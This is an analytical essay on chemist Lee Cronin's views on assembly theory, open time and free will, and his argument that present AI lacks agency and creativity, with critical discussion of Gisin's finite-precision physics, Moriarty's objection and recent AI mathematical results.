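# Lee Cronin on free will, time and creativity, and his case against AI agency

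## Who Lee Cronin is and what his argument rests on

Leroy "Lee" Cronin is a British chemist who holds the Regius Chair of Chemistry at the University of Glasgow. He works on the origin of life, the problem of how chemistry without genes or cells came to produce things that copy themselves and evolve. His closest collaborator on theory is Sara Walker, a physicist and astrobiologist at Arizona State University. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), they began working together after a 2012 NASA astrobiology workshop, having each concluded that accounts of what came before biology lacked a "driving force." Their answer is assembly theory, a framework for measuring how much selection it took to produce an object.

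Cronin is also a blunt critic of the idea that AI could become dangerous on its own. He believes that humans have free will, that time is a basic feature of the universe and that the future is not fixed. He argues from these views that present AI only reworks its training data, has no intentions and cannot turn into a dangerous agent. He has used the technology himself, and in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Lee Cronin* he describes training a generative model in his laboratory to design molecules that fit a given binding site.

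Cronin connects chemistry to free will through a claim about the origin of life. He holds that the initial conditions of the universe did not contain the emergence of life, and in principle could not have. His favourite example is Taxol, a complicated molecule that yew trees make. Taxol exists, he says, because of a long and accidental history on Earth, and nothing about the early universe determined that it would. Most of what he says about time, creativity and AI is based on this idea.

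### Assembly theory, as far as the argument needs it

Assembly theory defines an object as something that is finite, lasts for a while, can be broken into basic parts, and that an observer can tell apart from other things. An object's assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from its basic parts, when anything already built along the way can be reused.

The standard illustration is the word BANANA, which comes from Marshall, Murray and Cronin (2017), in *A probabilistic framework for identifying biosignatures using Pathway Complexity*, written when the index still went by the name Pathway Complexity. The basic parts are the letters B, A and N. Adding one letter at a time gives BA, BAN, BANA, BANAN and BANANA, which is five joins. Reuse saves one:

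1. Join N and A to make NA.
2. Join NA to another NA to make NANA.
3. Join B and A to make BA.
4. Join BA and NANA to make BANANA.

No shorter route exists, so the assembly index is 4. The more a string repeats itself, the more steps are saved. Marshall and colleagues ran an algorithm on four 60-character strings, each of which would take 59 steps to build one character at a time. The word "redrum" written ten times scored 9, a passage of *Green Eggs and Ham* 25, a passage of *Dracula* 53 and a string of random letters 57.

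Because gibberish scores higher than Bram Stoker's writing, a high index is not by itself evidence of selection. Assembly theory therefore adds a second quantity, the copy number, which is how many identical copies of an object an observer finds. Chance might produce one very complex molecule, but it is unlikely to produce the same one ten thousand times. Many identical copies of a complex object therefore point to something that makes them, such as a cell or a factory.

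Sharma, Czégel and colleagues (2023), in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, the *Nature* paper that made the theory famous, combined the two quantities in one equation:

A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) / N_T, summed from i = 1 to N

Here A is the "assembly" of a collection of objects, meaning the total selection needed to produce it. N is the number of different kinds of object in the collection, and i labels each kind. The assembly index of kind i is aᵢ and its copy number is nᵢ. N_T is the total number of objects, counting every copy, and dividing by it lets researchers compare large collections with small ones. The letter e is Euler's number, about 2.718.

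Two features matter. Subtracting 1 from the copy number means that a one-off contributes nothing, however intricate it is. And the index sits in an exponent, so depth counts for far more than abundance. Take a collection of 100 objects, ten of them copies of BANANA and the other 90 all different. Its assembly is e⁴ × 9/100, or about 4.9. Swap the ten BANANAs for ten copies of something with an index of 15 and the figure jumps to roughly 294,000. (Cronin and Walker have since altered the equation a little. Their 2026 version counts all the copies of any object that occurs more than once, and multiplies the total by a constant.)

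Instruments such as mass spectrometers can estimate a molecule's index by breaking the molecule up. Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* that, in experiments so far, molecules with an index above 15 have turned up only in samples from living things. The test samples included Scotch whisky, beer and a few specimens that NASA supplied without identifying them.

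Critics dispute how new any of this is. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) argues that the theory's measures in effect approximate algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given thing. Kempes and colleagues, who include Cronin and Walker, respond with examples where the assembly index and standard compression methods disagree. They also prove that computing the index is NP-complete, whereas the compression methods in question run in polynomial time. These results show that the measures differ, but they don't quite answer the charge that one approximates the other.

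Cronin's case about AI mostly does not depend on this dispute, because he draws on assembly theory for its picture of history. In the Fridman conversation, he does not calculate an assembly index for a language model or its outputs, and he does not use a threshold of 15 in his reasons for dismissing AI doom.

### From possible to contingent

Assembly theory describes four nested spaces. The largest, the "assembly universe", holds every combination of the basic parts, whether or not physics permits it. The next, "assembly possible", holds only what the laws of nature allow. "Assembly contingent" is smaller still and holds only what earlier steps have made reachable. The smallest, "assembly observed", holds what people actually find.

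Cronin cares most about the step from assembly possible to assembly contingent. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he explains that in assembly possible every useful part is available at once, without any work to make it, so "you could make anything". In assembly contingent, a highly assembled object can't exist until the steps leading up to it have happened. He compares this to the difference between imagining that Teslas spring into being and having a factory that puts the parts together in sequence. He adds that the memory involved must be stored in a physical process, rather than being something mystical in the universe.

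Sharma and colleagues put the distinction into a simple growth model. Write N_a for the number of objects with assembly index a. New objects one step deeper then appear at the rate

dN_(a+1)/dt = k_d × (N_a)^α

where k_d sets the pace of discovery and α, a number from 0 to 1, describes selection. When α equals 1, everything built so far is available for the next step, and that case marks the boundary of assembly possible. When α is below 1, only some of it is, and the system has entered assembly contingent. So the paper draws the line a little differently from Cronin's spoken version. Even at its boundary case, objects depend on what came before them, and selection is what makes the difference.

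The paper illustrates this with a simulation of chain molecules, which start from a single link and grow by joining. In one version, the program joined two chains picked at random. In the other, it always joined the newest chain to a random one, as a crude stand-in for selection. Each version ran for up to 10,000 steps and was repeated 25 times. The runs with selection made a smaller share of the possible chains but reached more complex ones. The paper acknowledges that its models put selection in by hand, so the simulation shows what selection does once it exists, but not how it starts. The handedness of proteins is a real example of the same narrowing. Physics allows proteins built from both left-handed and right-handed amino acids, but early events can commit a lineage to the left-handed kind, and everything later has to build on that.

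All this means that history matters and that time has a direction, since parts must exist before the wholes made from them. But counting joins does not establish that the future is open. A universe in which every event was settled in advance would also have to produce cells before chemists, and its inhabitants would find the same layers of dependence when they took things apart. The 2023 paper presents assembly theory as a framework that leaves the laws of physics as they are. Cronin and Walker add the open future as a further commitment in *The Physics of Causation* (2026), where they call the idea that selection works on an open and undetermined future a "key conjecture".

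### Determinism, the block universe and free will

Four terms from philosophy carry much of the argument, and Cronin tends to run them together.

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. If it is true, the state of the universe a billion years ago already settled what anyone will have for breakfast tomorrow, even if nobody could predict it.

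The block universe is the view that past, present and future all exist equally and that the passage of time is not fundamental. On this view, yesterday's and tomorrow's events are equally real but at different times, much as Glasgow and Arizona are equally real but in different places.

Believing in an open future means believing that more than one future is possible given everything that is true now. On this view, you could have either porridge or toast for breakfast tomorrow, and there is no fact yet about which it will be.

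Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Compatibilists typically say that people act freely when they act on their own reasons and nobody is forcing them, even if earlier causes fixed those reasons.

Determinism and the block universe are different claims, and either could hold without the other. A block universe might contain a radioactive decay that no earlier state fixed, and a universe where time really passes might still have only one possible future. In the Fridman conversation, Cronin says that a universe with no time is deterministic, and that nobody has free will in a deterministic universe. He treats the block universe as if it guaranteed determinism. He also assumes that compatibilism is false, and offers no argument against it there. That is a substantial assumption, since many philosophers are compatibilists.

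### The argument in four steps

Cronin does not appear to have published a formal version of his case against AI agency. The following argument is a reconstruction from his interviews, and the order of the steps and the word "so" are not his.

1. Time is fundamental, and the future is open.
2. An open future leaves room for genuine novelty and for free will.
3. Present AI reworks the past, and its intentions come from the people who build and prompt it.
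4. So present AI is not an agent, and the probability of AI doom is zero.

Cronin told Fridman, "I think there's a 0% chance of AGI doom," and then repeated the number.

The argument has a few gaps. Steps 1 and 2 describe the whole universe, including computers. If an open future makes room for novelty in a brain, the argument needs a further premise to explain why it doesn't do so in a data centre. Step 3 is about present systems, but the zero in step 4 covers whatever people build later. Step 4 also assumes that only an agent could cause the catastrophe in question. Someone might accept all the claims about agency and still worry about a powerful system that does harm without intending anything.

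Twice in the conversation, Cronin argues from free will to time. He tells Fridman that anyone who believes in free will must conclude that time is fundamental. The reconstruction goes the other way, from time to free will, and using each to support the other would be circular. Cronin can avoid this because he has a separate argument for the open future, which starts from the limited precision of physical objects and does not mention free will. But step 1 then depends entirely on that argument.

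### How firm the record is

Cronin states these views most fully in his December 2023 conversation with Fridman, which runs for more than three hours. He often thinks aloud in it, and while trying to say where novelty comes from he remarks, "I'm making this up as I go along". He admits that he does not understand randomness, and credits the AI researcher Joscha Bach with showing him this. He also says he used to regard free will as just a consequence of selection, but his view has changed. It is fairer to hold him to the claims he returns to and defends under pressure than to the exact wording of improvised remarks. Those claims include the link between free will and time, his view that AI's intentions come from humans, and his dismissal of AI doom.

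When Cronin told Fridman what AI could do, ChatGPT was about a year old. Cronin gave later interviews in October 2024, November 2025 and January 2026, and where these differ from the Fridman conversation, they are the better guide to his current views.

His papers with Walker are more careful and narrower in scope. *The Physics of Causation* discusses time, causes and the open future, so it is relevant to step 1 and to the part of step 2 about novelty. It contains no argument about free will or about whether AI is an agent. The little it says about machines does not obviously match Cronin's own view. Cronin and Walker class "agential, intelligent, and technological forms" together as derivatives of life, and they cite an essay by Walker titled "AI Is Life". Cronin holds that the universe is not deterministic. When Fridman asked whether Walker shared this view, Cronin said he would not speak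 for her, "but roughly".

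## Why Cronin thinks time is fundamental and the future open

Cronin's case for an open future starts with the precision of numbers. Determinism needs a definite starting state as well as laws. Cronin doesn't dispute the laws here, but he thinks the starting state can never be exact enough to determine what follows. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he credits the idea to Nicolas Gisin, a physicist at the University of Geneva, and warns that he is going to "butcher" it.

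### The finite-precision argument

Cronin asks Fridman to picture two objects colliding in space. If Newton's mechanics is deterministic, their exact starting coordinates settle what happens. His argument against this runs roughly as follows:

1. The starting values fix the outcome only if they are infinitely precise.
2. A finite object cannot store an infinitely long number. A golf ball, for example, can store its coordinates down to the scale of its atoms but no further.
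3. So the object has no infinitely precise starting values.
4. So the start does not fix the outcome.

Cronin doesn't spell out step 3, but he can't get from step 2 to step 4 without it.

The doubling map shows why the missing digits matter. It doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole part if there is one, and repeats. Starting from 0.6875, this gives 0.375, then 0.75, then 0.5. In binary, 0.6875 is 0.1011, and doubling moves the digits one place to the left, just as multiplying by ten does in decimal. The first digit after the point is 1 if the number is in the upper half of the range and 0 if it is in the lower half. So the starting digits 1, 0, 1, 1 already give the sequence upper, lower, upper, upper.

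Now suppose the starting number has 50 binary digits and nothing after them. The first digit determines which half the number is in at step 0, the second determines it for step 1, and the fiftieth for step 49. Step 50 is undetermined because there is no fifty-first digit. Fifty digits specify the number to about one part in 10^15, but they cover only 50 steps, and doubling the precision adds only one more step. If a golf ball could store a digit in each of its roughly 10^24 atoms, the digits would run out after about 10^24 steps.

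Cronin means that the missing digit does not exist yet, so step 50 is open. He tells Fridman that his point is "deeper" than chaos. Ordinary chaos theory is compatible with determinism, because it treats the digit as existing but unknown, which makes step 50 unpredictable but already settled.

His argument still depends on chaos. In one collision between two golf balls, a missing fifty-first digit would change the result by far too little to notice. The missing digit matters only in systems that keep magnifying small differences, as the doubling map does.

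### What Gisin argues

In *Classical and intuitionistic mathematical languages shape our understanding of time in physics*, Gisin (2020) uses a decimal version of the same map. At each step the digits move one place to the left, and the leading digit might stand for today's weather, from 0 for pouring rain to 9 for bright sun. If every digit exists at the start, the weather on every future day is already determined.

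Gisin doubts that every digit exists for a slightly different reason from Cronin, who asks whether a golf ball can store its own coordinates. Gisin starts from the claim that a finite volume of space can hold only a finite amount of information. Del Santo and Gisin (2019), in *Physics without Determinism*, link this to the Bekenstein bound, a limit that came out of work on black holes. A typical real number has endless patternless digits, which amount to infinite information, so they conclude that no physical quantity has such a value. This is a better argument than Cronin's, because an object can have a position without recording it.

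Del Santo and Gisin replace real numbers with what they call finite information quantities. At any moment, the leading digits of such a quantity have definite values. Each later digit has only a propensity, a number q between 0 and 1 that measures its tendency to turn out as 1. Far enough along, every propensity is exactly ½. The information in a digit is

I = 1 − H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

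A settled digit has a q of 0 or 1 and carries one bit. A digit with a q of 0.3 carries about 0.12 bits, and one with a q of ½ carries none. The total therefore stays finite even though the list of digits never ends, and more digits settle as time passes.

But finite information does not by itself make the future open. The number ⅓ is 0.010101… in binary, and "repeat 01 forever" describes it completely. If the doubling map starts at ⅓, it alternates between the lower and upper halves forever, so its whole future is fixed. Cronin asks Fridman how anyone could store an infinitely long number in a finite object. For some numbers, it is enough to store the rule that generates the digits.

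Del Santo and Gisin grant that a physics of fractions would preserve determinism, but they reject such a physics because a square with sides of length 1 has a diagonal of √2, which is not a fraction. They also consider allowing every number that a finite program can produce, which would include √2, but say that this could look ad hoc. A determinist might accept that. So the finite-precision argument also needs the premise that the real world's starting values are not numbers that a finite program can produce, and Cronin doesn't supply it.

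Del Santo and Gisin acknowledge that their proposal also doesn't explain what makes an undetermined digit definite, or when. They call this the "classical measurement problem" and leave it unsolved. Digits can't become definite at one universal rate, because a faster version of the map might use up a thousand digits per step. They may become definite spontaneously, or when a larger system, such as a measuring instrument, requires a value.

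### Does a missing record mean a missing value?

The obvious reply to Cronin is that storing a value, knowing it and having it are different things. Kwok (2020) develops a version of this reply against Del Santo and Gisin in *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?*. A pencil's length might be √2 in one unit and a different number in another. The length is physically real, but the numbers only represent it. A determinist therefore needs the world to have a definite state at each moment, but doesn't need an infinite string of digits to exist inside the pencil.

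I think this reply works against the golf ball example but is less decisive against Gisin. Changing the unit can remove an awkward number. If the pencil is the unit, its length is exactly 1. But the ratio between the lengths of the pencil and the desk is the same in every unit, and its digits may go on forever without a pattern. The disagreement is about whether a definite ratio "contains" infinite information or merely allows an infinitely long description, a question Kwok admits to leaving open.

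Gisin accepts that his approach presupposes indeterminism instead of deriving it, but replies that standard mathematics presupposes infinite information in the same way. He also concedes that no observation can decide between determinism and indeterminism, since anyone can claim that God threw all the dice before the Big Bang and wrote the results into the initial conditions. In *Indeterminism in Physics and Intuitionistic Mathematics* (2020), he concludes that physics is equally compatible with a deterministic and an indeterministic world.

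Cronin goes much further, answering "Impossible" when Fridman suggests that perfect information might allow a perfect forecast. He also says he would love to do an experiment proving that time is fundamental. If Gisin is right about the two views, no experiment could do that unless someone first changed the theory to make different predictions. Del Santo and Gisin describe one such change, in which the laws of motion are themselves random, so even a well-behaved pendulum would show some noise.

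Quantum mechanics doesn't settle whether the future is open. Its standard version gives only probabilities, but it also has deterministic interpretations. One of them, due to the physicist David Bohm, gives particles exact positions that nobody can fully know. Del Santo and Gisin note that Bohm's version would not be deterministic if those positions held only finite information, so whether it is deterministic depends on the same dispute.

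### Hilbert, Brouwer and next week's snow

Cronin traces the disagreement to two early twentieth-century mathematicians, David Hilbert and Luitzen Egbertus Brouwer. He says that Hilbert allowed infinite numbers and Brouwer held that all numbers are finite, but they actually disagreed about whether an infinite string of digits is ever complete. Hilbert treated a real number as a finished object with all its digits, while Brouwer treated it as a process that unfolds in time and never finishes, with only finitely many digits available at any stage. Hilbert is also an odd choice of opponent because, as Gisin points out, he held that physics should never include actual infinities.

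In Brouwer's approach, known as intuitionistic mathematics, a statement counts as true once a construction establishes it, and false once a construction rules it out. An unfinished sequence may provide neither. So intuitionists don't accept, as a general rule, the law of the excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false.

In an example from Gisin, each flip of a coin places a number just above or just below ½, first 0.1 away, then 0.01, then 0.001, and so on. The number freezes where it is if the coin lands the same way enough times in a row, and the required run gets longer as the flips go on. If the number freezes, it is greater or less than ½ depending on which side it was on. There is a real chance that it never freezes, in which case it closes in on exactly ½. Until it freezes, nothing makes the statement "this number is less than ½" true or false.

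Cronin applies the same idea to the weather. He says that the question of whether it will snow in New York next week has no true-or-false answer now but will have one when people look back. From this he concludes that time is fundamental.

The snow example doesn't support that conclusion. Gisin has a nearly identical example about rain at Piccadilly Circus in a year's time, and he states it conditionally. The forecast is already true or false if determinism is true, even if nobody can work out which, and it is neither if the future is open. So the snow example describes what an open future would be like but gives a determinist no reason to believe in one.

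An open future does not require Brouwer's logic either. *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021) argues that theories in ordinary logic might represent an indeterministic world equally well. It adds that physics needs an objective time, whereas Brouwer's is arguably subjective because it is the time of an idealised mathematician making choices. Gisin's version replaces the mathematician with a random process in nature, and *Naturalistic intuitionism for physics* (2025) explains how the resulting view differs from Brouwer's on time, logic and truth.

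### A universe too big to contain its future

Cronin says the universe is too big to contain its own future. Part of what he means is that vastly more things could exist than ever will. In *The Physics of Causation*, Cronin and Walker put the number of possible molecules lighter than 1,000 atomic mass units at perhaps 10^100, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Nature could never make all these molecules, and no computer built from those atoms could list them all.

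This is a good argument against a perfect forecaster inside the universe, but a poor one against determinism. Determinism requires only that there be a single future, not that the present contain a copy of it. The doubling map started at ⅓, for example, has an endless future that follows from a one-line description. A block universe doesn't need to fit its future into the present either.

Cronin also argues that because the future is bigger than the present, present and future states don't match one to one, so there must be a little indeterminism. But the future is bigger in this sense only if it includes many possibilities that are still open. A determinist would say that each present state leads to one future state, so there is no mismatch.

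Cronin says the universe is deterministic looking backwards and undetermined going forwards, and jokes that this is "having my cake and eating it". "Settled" would be a better word for the past than "deterministic". Nobody can change yesterday's roulette result, but that doesn't mean earlier events made it inevitable. If some past events were once open, then determinism is false of the past too.

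Working out the past also takes more than a rule. The doubling map discards a binary digit at every step, so both 0.2 and 0.7 lead to 0.4. Someone who knew only the 0.4 couldn't tell which came before it. A record of the discarded digits would settle it, and Cronin and Walker do describe the past as recorded in existing objects. They describe the past as closed and the future as causally open. On their account, the universe is a static block only up to the present, because future events don't exist yet.

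### Time as an object with a size

In *Time is an object* (2023), an essay for the online magazine Aeon, Walker and Cronin draw on assembly theory to propose that time is a material property of complex objects, with a physical size that laboratories can measure in molecules. They contrast this view with Newton's, which treated time as a fixed backdrop to events, and Einstein's, which joined time to space and led to the block universe.

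An object's size in time comes from its assembly index. A computer could not have existed in the early universe, because stars, heavy elements, life, tools and the idea of computing all had to come first. *Assembly Theory of Time*, a summary of the version in the magazine *American Scientist*, describes objects like this as large in time. New objects are built from existing ones, so the range of possible futures grows as objects become more complex.

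"Size" here can mean either a number of steps or a length of time. The assembly index counts steps that must come in some order, but it doesn't measure how long they take. The shortest assembly path for Taxol has 23 steps. We can't tell from that number how long a yew tree takes to make the molecule, or how many millions of years evolution took to produce the yew.

The essay is also more cautious about determinism than Cronin was later that year. According to the summary, Walker and Cronin allowed that the universe may be entirely deterministic, but held that its future would still be impossible to predict fully, even in principle. They also wrote that the future is determined, but not until it happens. On the podcast in December 2023, Cronin told Fridman that the universe is non-deterministic. Only this later position gives him the open future that his argument needs.

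### Novelty first, determinism second

Cronin and Walker return to the subject in *The Physics of Causation*. They start with novelty and ask how anything becomes predictable, whereas physicists often start from fixed laws and try to explain novelty.

Cronin and Walker argue that new types of object arise through selection. Objects interact with surroundings that are not yet clearly divided into types, and occasionally an interaction produces something that fits no existing type. Most such products vanish without a trace. A few last long enough for copies to form and for other processes to reuse them, and they become a new type of object with an assembly index only then. Cronin and Walker call this "delayed discretisation". Once a mechanism for making the object persists, the object becomes predictable. Cells, for example, have reliably made ribosomes, the structures that build proteins,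 for billions of years. Determinism is "emergent" in this sense because selection builds up the regularity, which lasts only as long as the mechanisms behind it.

This is a reasonable account of how local regularities arise, but it doesn't show that the future is open. Cronin and Walker argue that no single algorithm with a fixed list of objects and rules could predict which new types will appear. Even if that is true, a process that can't be predicted can still have only one possible outcome. They cite Gisin for the claim that the future is open, so *The Physics of Causation* has the same gap as the finite-precision argument.

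It may even widen it. Gisin says, at least in outline, that true randomness in nature settles the undetermined digits. Cronin and Walker say that open-ended novelty does not come from randomness. They explain how new things survive, but it is much less clear what makes one new thing appear rather than another.

### The problem with the units

*The Physics of Causation* also tries to connect assembly steps to time on a clock. It begins with a "virtual copy number", v, which counts the earlier structures that one copy of an object implies. Cronin and Walker let v grow over time t at a rate h, and set h equal to both a time interval, Δt, and 1/P, where P is the number of possibilities from which each step selects:

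v = (1 + h)^t

h = Δt = 1/P

a = t/P

Here a is the assembly index. The last line gives t = aP, and substituting that into the first gives v = (1 + 1/P)^(aP). As P grows without limit, this approaches e^a, the weighting in the assembly equation.

In *What time is it in Assembly Space?* (2026), Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, objects that the units don't work. A growth rate has units of "per second", a time interval has units of seconds, and 1/P is a pure number, but the derivation treats h as all three. For example, if P is 10, Taxol's index of 23 gives a t of 230, but there is no way to tell from the equations whether that means seconds or centuries.

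Moriarty considers the natural fix, treating t as a count of steps. The algebra then works, but it is just the formula for compound interest at 100% per step, and t is no longer tied to clock time. Cronin and Walker don't say how long a step takes, which they would need to do to restore that link, or explain why the growth rate per step is 1, which they would need to do to justify the exact weighting. If t is instead clock time, letting P grow without limit means that every object takes forever to form.

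Moriarty extends the objection to the claim that some objects can form spontaneously "in finite time" while others need selection. Any process with a constant rate above zero has a finite average waiting time, so the distinction can't be drawn without actual rates. Cronin and Walker could answer that they are describing what is causally possible, not how fast it happens. Moriarty replies that temperatures, energy barriers and rates determine which paths chemistry actually takes. A complex molecule with low barriers may form faster than a simple one behind a high barrier.

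The objection to the units looks correct. Moriarty's comment is dated 4 December 2026, and Cronin and Walker had no known reply as of 5 December.

Moriarty's objection most damages the Aeon essay's idea, because an assembly index with no timescale can't measure how much time an object contains. It also removes the physical justification for the exponential in the assembly equation, although Cronin and Walker could keep the exponential as a chosen weighting. The derivation couldn't have supported an open future anyway, because Cronin and Walker assumed one when they let P go to infinity. The assembly index still works as a count of steps. The objection doesn't affect the finite-precision argument, which uses neither the assembly index nor the equation for clock time.

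## Creativity as unpredictable novelty, and whether AI can produce it

Cronin wants an open future because he thinks it leaves room for creativity. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he defines novelty as a new configuration that is not predictable from the past and that you discover in the present. He adds that people have gone "AI mad" because they misunderstand novelty.

The definition is too broad. A well-shuffled pack of cards is almost certainly in an order that no pack has ever been in, and nobody could have predicted it, but a shuffle isn't creative. Cronin says that novelty must also be "truly different", but he doesn't explain what that means. He knows that randomness is a problem for him, because Bach had told him that random choices wouldn't make anyone free, and he improvised "constrained opportunity" as an alternative.

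Cronin's main natural example here is again Taxol, which he is confident exists nowhere else in the universe. The number of possible molecules makes that a reasonable guess, but it remains a guess because evolution doesn't pick molecules at random from all the possible ones, and nobody has looked for Taxol on other planets.

Assembly theory also can't identify novelty when it first appears. The first Taxol molecule, for example, would have added nothing to the assembly equation because only one copy existed.

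According to Cronin, novelty arises when things with different histories meet, and the more their histories differ, the more novelty results. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined a screw press like the ones winemakers used with a metalworker's skill at casting type. Cronin thinks the brain is good at this sort of mixing because its environment keeps supplying new material. Once a new thing exists, it joins the stock of familiar things.

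Nothing in this account excludes machines. Developers train language models on writing from thousands of fields, which brings together more histories than any one person could. Cronin partly concedes this, saying that some people think creative leaps are just what cross-domain training produces, and that they may be right.

### Mining the past and mining the future

Cronin often says that AI "mines the past" while the human brain appears to "mine the future". He means that people can remember the past, examine the present and imagine what might come next, and that what they imagine can change what happens, as when someone imagines a bridge and it is built a few years later. He doesn't mean that information travels backwards in time.

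Cronin told Fridman that this breaks the laws of physics as we know them, but it doesn't appear to. The picture of the bridge is a present brain state, and present states cause later events in a deterministic universe too. Chess programs also evaluate positions that haven't happened yet and select a move accordingly.

Cronin's main argument for the limits of AI uses prime numbers. He says that a model trained on all the primes between 0 and 1,000 still won't have learned what a prime number is. In his view, it may start to guess, but it will never produce anything from outside its dataset.

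This point has some merit, because the 168 primes below 1,000 don't determine what comes next. The rule "divisible only by 1 and itself" fits the list, but so does "one of these 168 numbers and nothing else". A model that had only memorised the list would do perfectly in training and then fail on 1,009, the next prime.

Fridman replied that it wasn't obvious to him why a system couldn't produce an algorithm for finding primes. The sieve of Eratosthenes, which is more than 2,000 years old, shows how much difference that would make:

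1. Write down every whole number from 2 to 1,010.
2. Keep 2 and cross out all its other multiples.
3. Go to the next number that is still there, keep it, and cross out its other multiples.
4. Repeat until you have done this for 31. The next prime is 37, and 37 × 37 is already more than 1,010.

The numbers left by the sieve are prime. Just above 1,000, it removes the even numbers, then 1,005 as a multiple of 3, 1,001 as a multiple of 7, 1,003 as a multiple of 17 and 1,007 as a multiple of 19. That leaves 1,009, which the sieve identifies as prime without a prior example of it.

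So a system can produce results that aren't among its examples if it has a rule that also applies outside them. Cronin could answer that a language model would have been trained on text about the sieve, so it would only be using an old method to get a new number. That's fair, but the same is true of a child who learned the sieve at school. Coming up with a new method is harder.

Cronin responded by asking what reasoning is. He thinks that AI systems extend patterns without being able to explain them, and he borrows an example from the physicist David Deutsch. A chicken that is fed every day concludes that the farmer's visits are good for it, until one day the farmer kills it. People, Cronin says, come up with an explanation and then test it. This is a better objection than the one about primes because it specifies something AI would have to produce, and so it could turn out to be wrong.

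### The molecules with twelve heavy atoms

Cronin's own laboratory supplied a counterexample. His group trained a model on quantum-mechanical calculations of how electrons spread out in a large set of molecules. Given a target, such as a pocket in a protein, the model turns random noise into a cloud of electrons that sticks to the pocket without bumping into its walls. Another model translates the cloud into a string of letters describing a molecule, which a robot can try to make.

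These calculations require a great deal of computation for large molecules, so the training set included only molecules with up to nine heavy atoms, meaning atoms other than hydrogen. The model then generated molecules with twelve. Cronin said they looked pretty good and were new to his group, but were not truly novel, because the pocket had constrained them.

At least in size, these molecules were outside the range of the training data, so "interpolation" is the wrong word for them. You could still call them a modest step, since chemical bonds work the same way in a molecule with twelve heavy atoms as in one with nine. But Cronin's reason for denying that they were novel is poor, because a human chemist designing a drug for the same pocket would face the same constraint, and Cronin himself said that novelty comes from "constrained opportunity".

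Cronin eventually conceded that AI can generate new things, but said that how novel they are "remains to be seen". This is a much weaker position than claiming that a model will never produce anything from outside its dataset.

### The audit-trail test

Cronin also told Fridman that he would change his mind, or be "sold", if a system produced something truly novel that he could not predict even with a full audit trail of the past. The system could be a person, a chatbot or something else.

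Cronin deserves credit for offering a test and applying it to people too, but it isn't clear what he would be allowed to do with the audit trail. Programs usually get their random-looking choices from a seed, a starting number that determines all the later numbers. If engineers set up the hardware carefully and run the same program with the same inputs and seed, they get the same output every time.

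If rerunning a program counts as predicting it, no reproducible program can pass the unpredictability test. Even if a program proved a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century, Cronin could "predict" the proof by running the program again. A program that printed random digits from a Geiger counter would pass, since a second run would give different digits. People would also pass, but only because nobody knows how to rerun a person.

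If rerunning doesn't count, many deterministic programs pass, including some very simple ones. A cellular automaton, for example, is a grid of cells that a fixed rule updates one step at a time. In one called Rule 30, the cells form a row and each cell is 0 or 1. To get a cell's next value, ask whether its left neighbour is 1, and then whether the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. If exactly one of the answers is yes, the new value is 1. Otherwise it is 0. A single 1 surrounded by 0s grows like this:

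```
        1
       111
      11001
     1101111
    110010001
```

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues with no obvious pattern. The straightforward way to find the thousandth row is to compute the 999 rows before it.

Fridman asked Cronin how simple rules could produce so much complexity. Cronin first said that a cellular automaton is "just a number running", and that the complexity on Earth is different because it has a copy number and an assembly index. Less than a minute later, he said that cellular automata mine novelty in the future by iteration. To run one, he said, you need the starting state, the rules and time, and for some rules you can't predict the result.

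Cronin's two answers about Rule 30 contradict each other. If it is just a number running, so is every other deterministic program, and AI is ruled out before it is tested. If it mines novelty, then novelty requires neither a mind nor an open future, since each row has only one possible successor.

### What Cronin could say in reply

Cronin's best reply is probably to defend the strict version of the test. When a deterministic program starts, its output is already settled, even if nobody has seen it yet. In an open universe, a brain's next idea may not be settled beforehand. Engineers design digital computers to ignore tiny physical differences, by treating a range of voltages as 0 and another range as 1. If the openness of the future affects events through those differences, computers are built to prevent it from affecting their output. That would explain why an open future might help a brain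 but not a data centre, which Cronin's argument otherwise leaves unexplained.

The reply works only if the finite-precision argument is right and brains magnify tiny differences into ideas. It also suggests that an engineer could make a program creative by replacing its seed with a physical source of noise, which Cronin is unlikely to accept after what Bach told him. Most importantly, it makes the quality of the work irrelevant, so a machine could make every scientific discovery of the next century and still never pass this test.

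Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, distinguish a functionalist view of creativity, based on the observable features of a system's output, from an ontological one. The strict version of Cronin's test concerns the kind of process that made the output, although the test sounds functionalist because he asks to see an output.

Cronin could also give up on novelty and defend a different condition for creativity. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard considers the common view that creativity requires novelty, value and agency. Brainard allows that current AI may have a claim to the first two, but argues that it lacks agency, and also curiosity, the motivation to seek things like knowledge. This argument is more promising for Cronin, but his case would then depend on whether AI has agency, and his claims about novelty would no longer help him show that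 it doesn't.

### What AI discovered in 2026

Any reproducible run fails the strict version of the test, so results from 2026 can't change that outcome. But they matter a lot if Cronin has to predict an output without rerunning the program.

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns large systems of equations in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. For example, you can satisfy any two of the equations x − y = 1, y − z = 1 and x − z = 3, but not all three, since the first two make x − z equal to 2. The conjecture is that even when some solution satisfies 99% of the equations in a system, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, which means there is probably no fast way to do it.

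Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had been working towards a proof since about 2009. The proof depends on a code, a redundant way of writing information that makes errors easier to detect. On the night of the release, she texted Aaronson that the AI had invented a "completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness". She also found the paper horribly written, with often irrelevant citations.

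After some weeks of study, she described the innovation more calmly. In a talk abstract included in Aaronson (2026), *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, she calls it "Hadamard with a noise test", after the well-known Hadamard code. Earlier attempts had used that code and another called the long code, and had got stuck, but the new one gets around the limitations of both.

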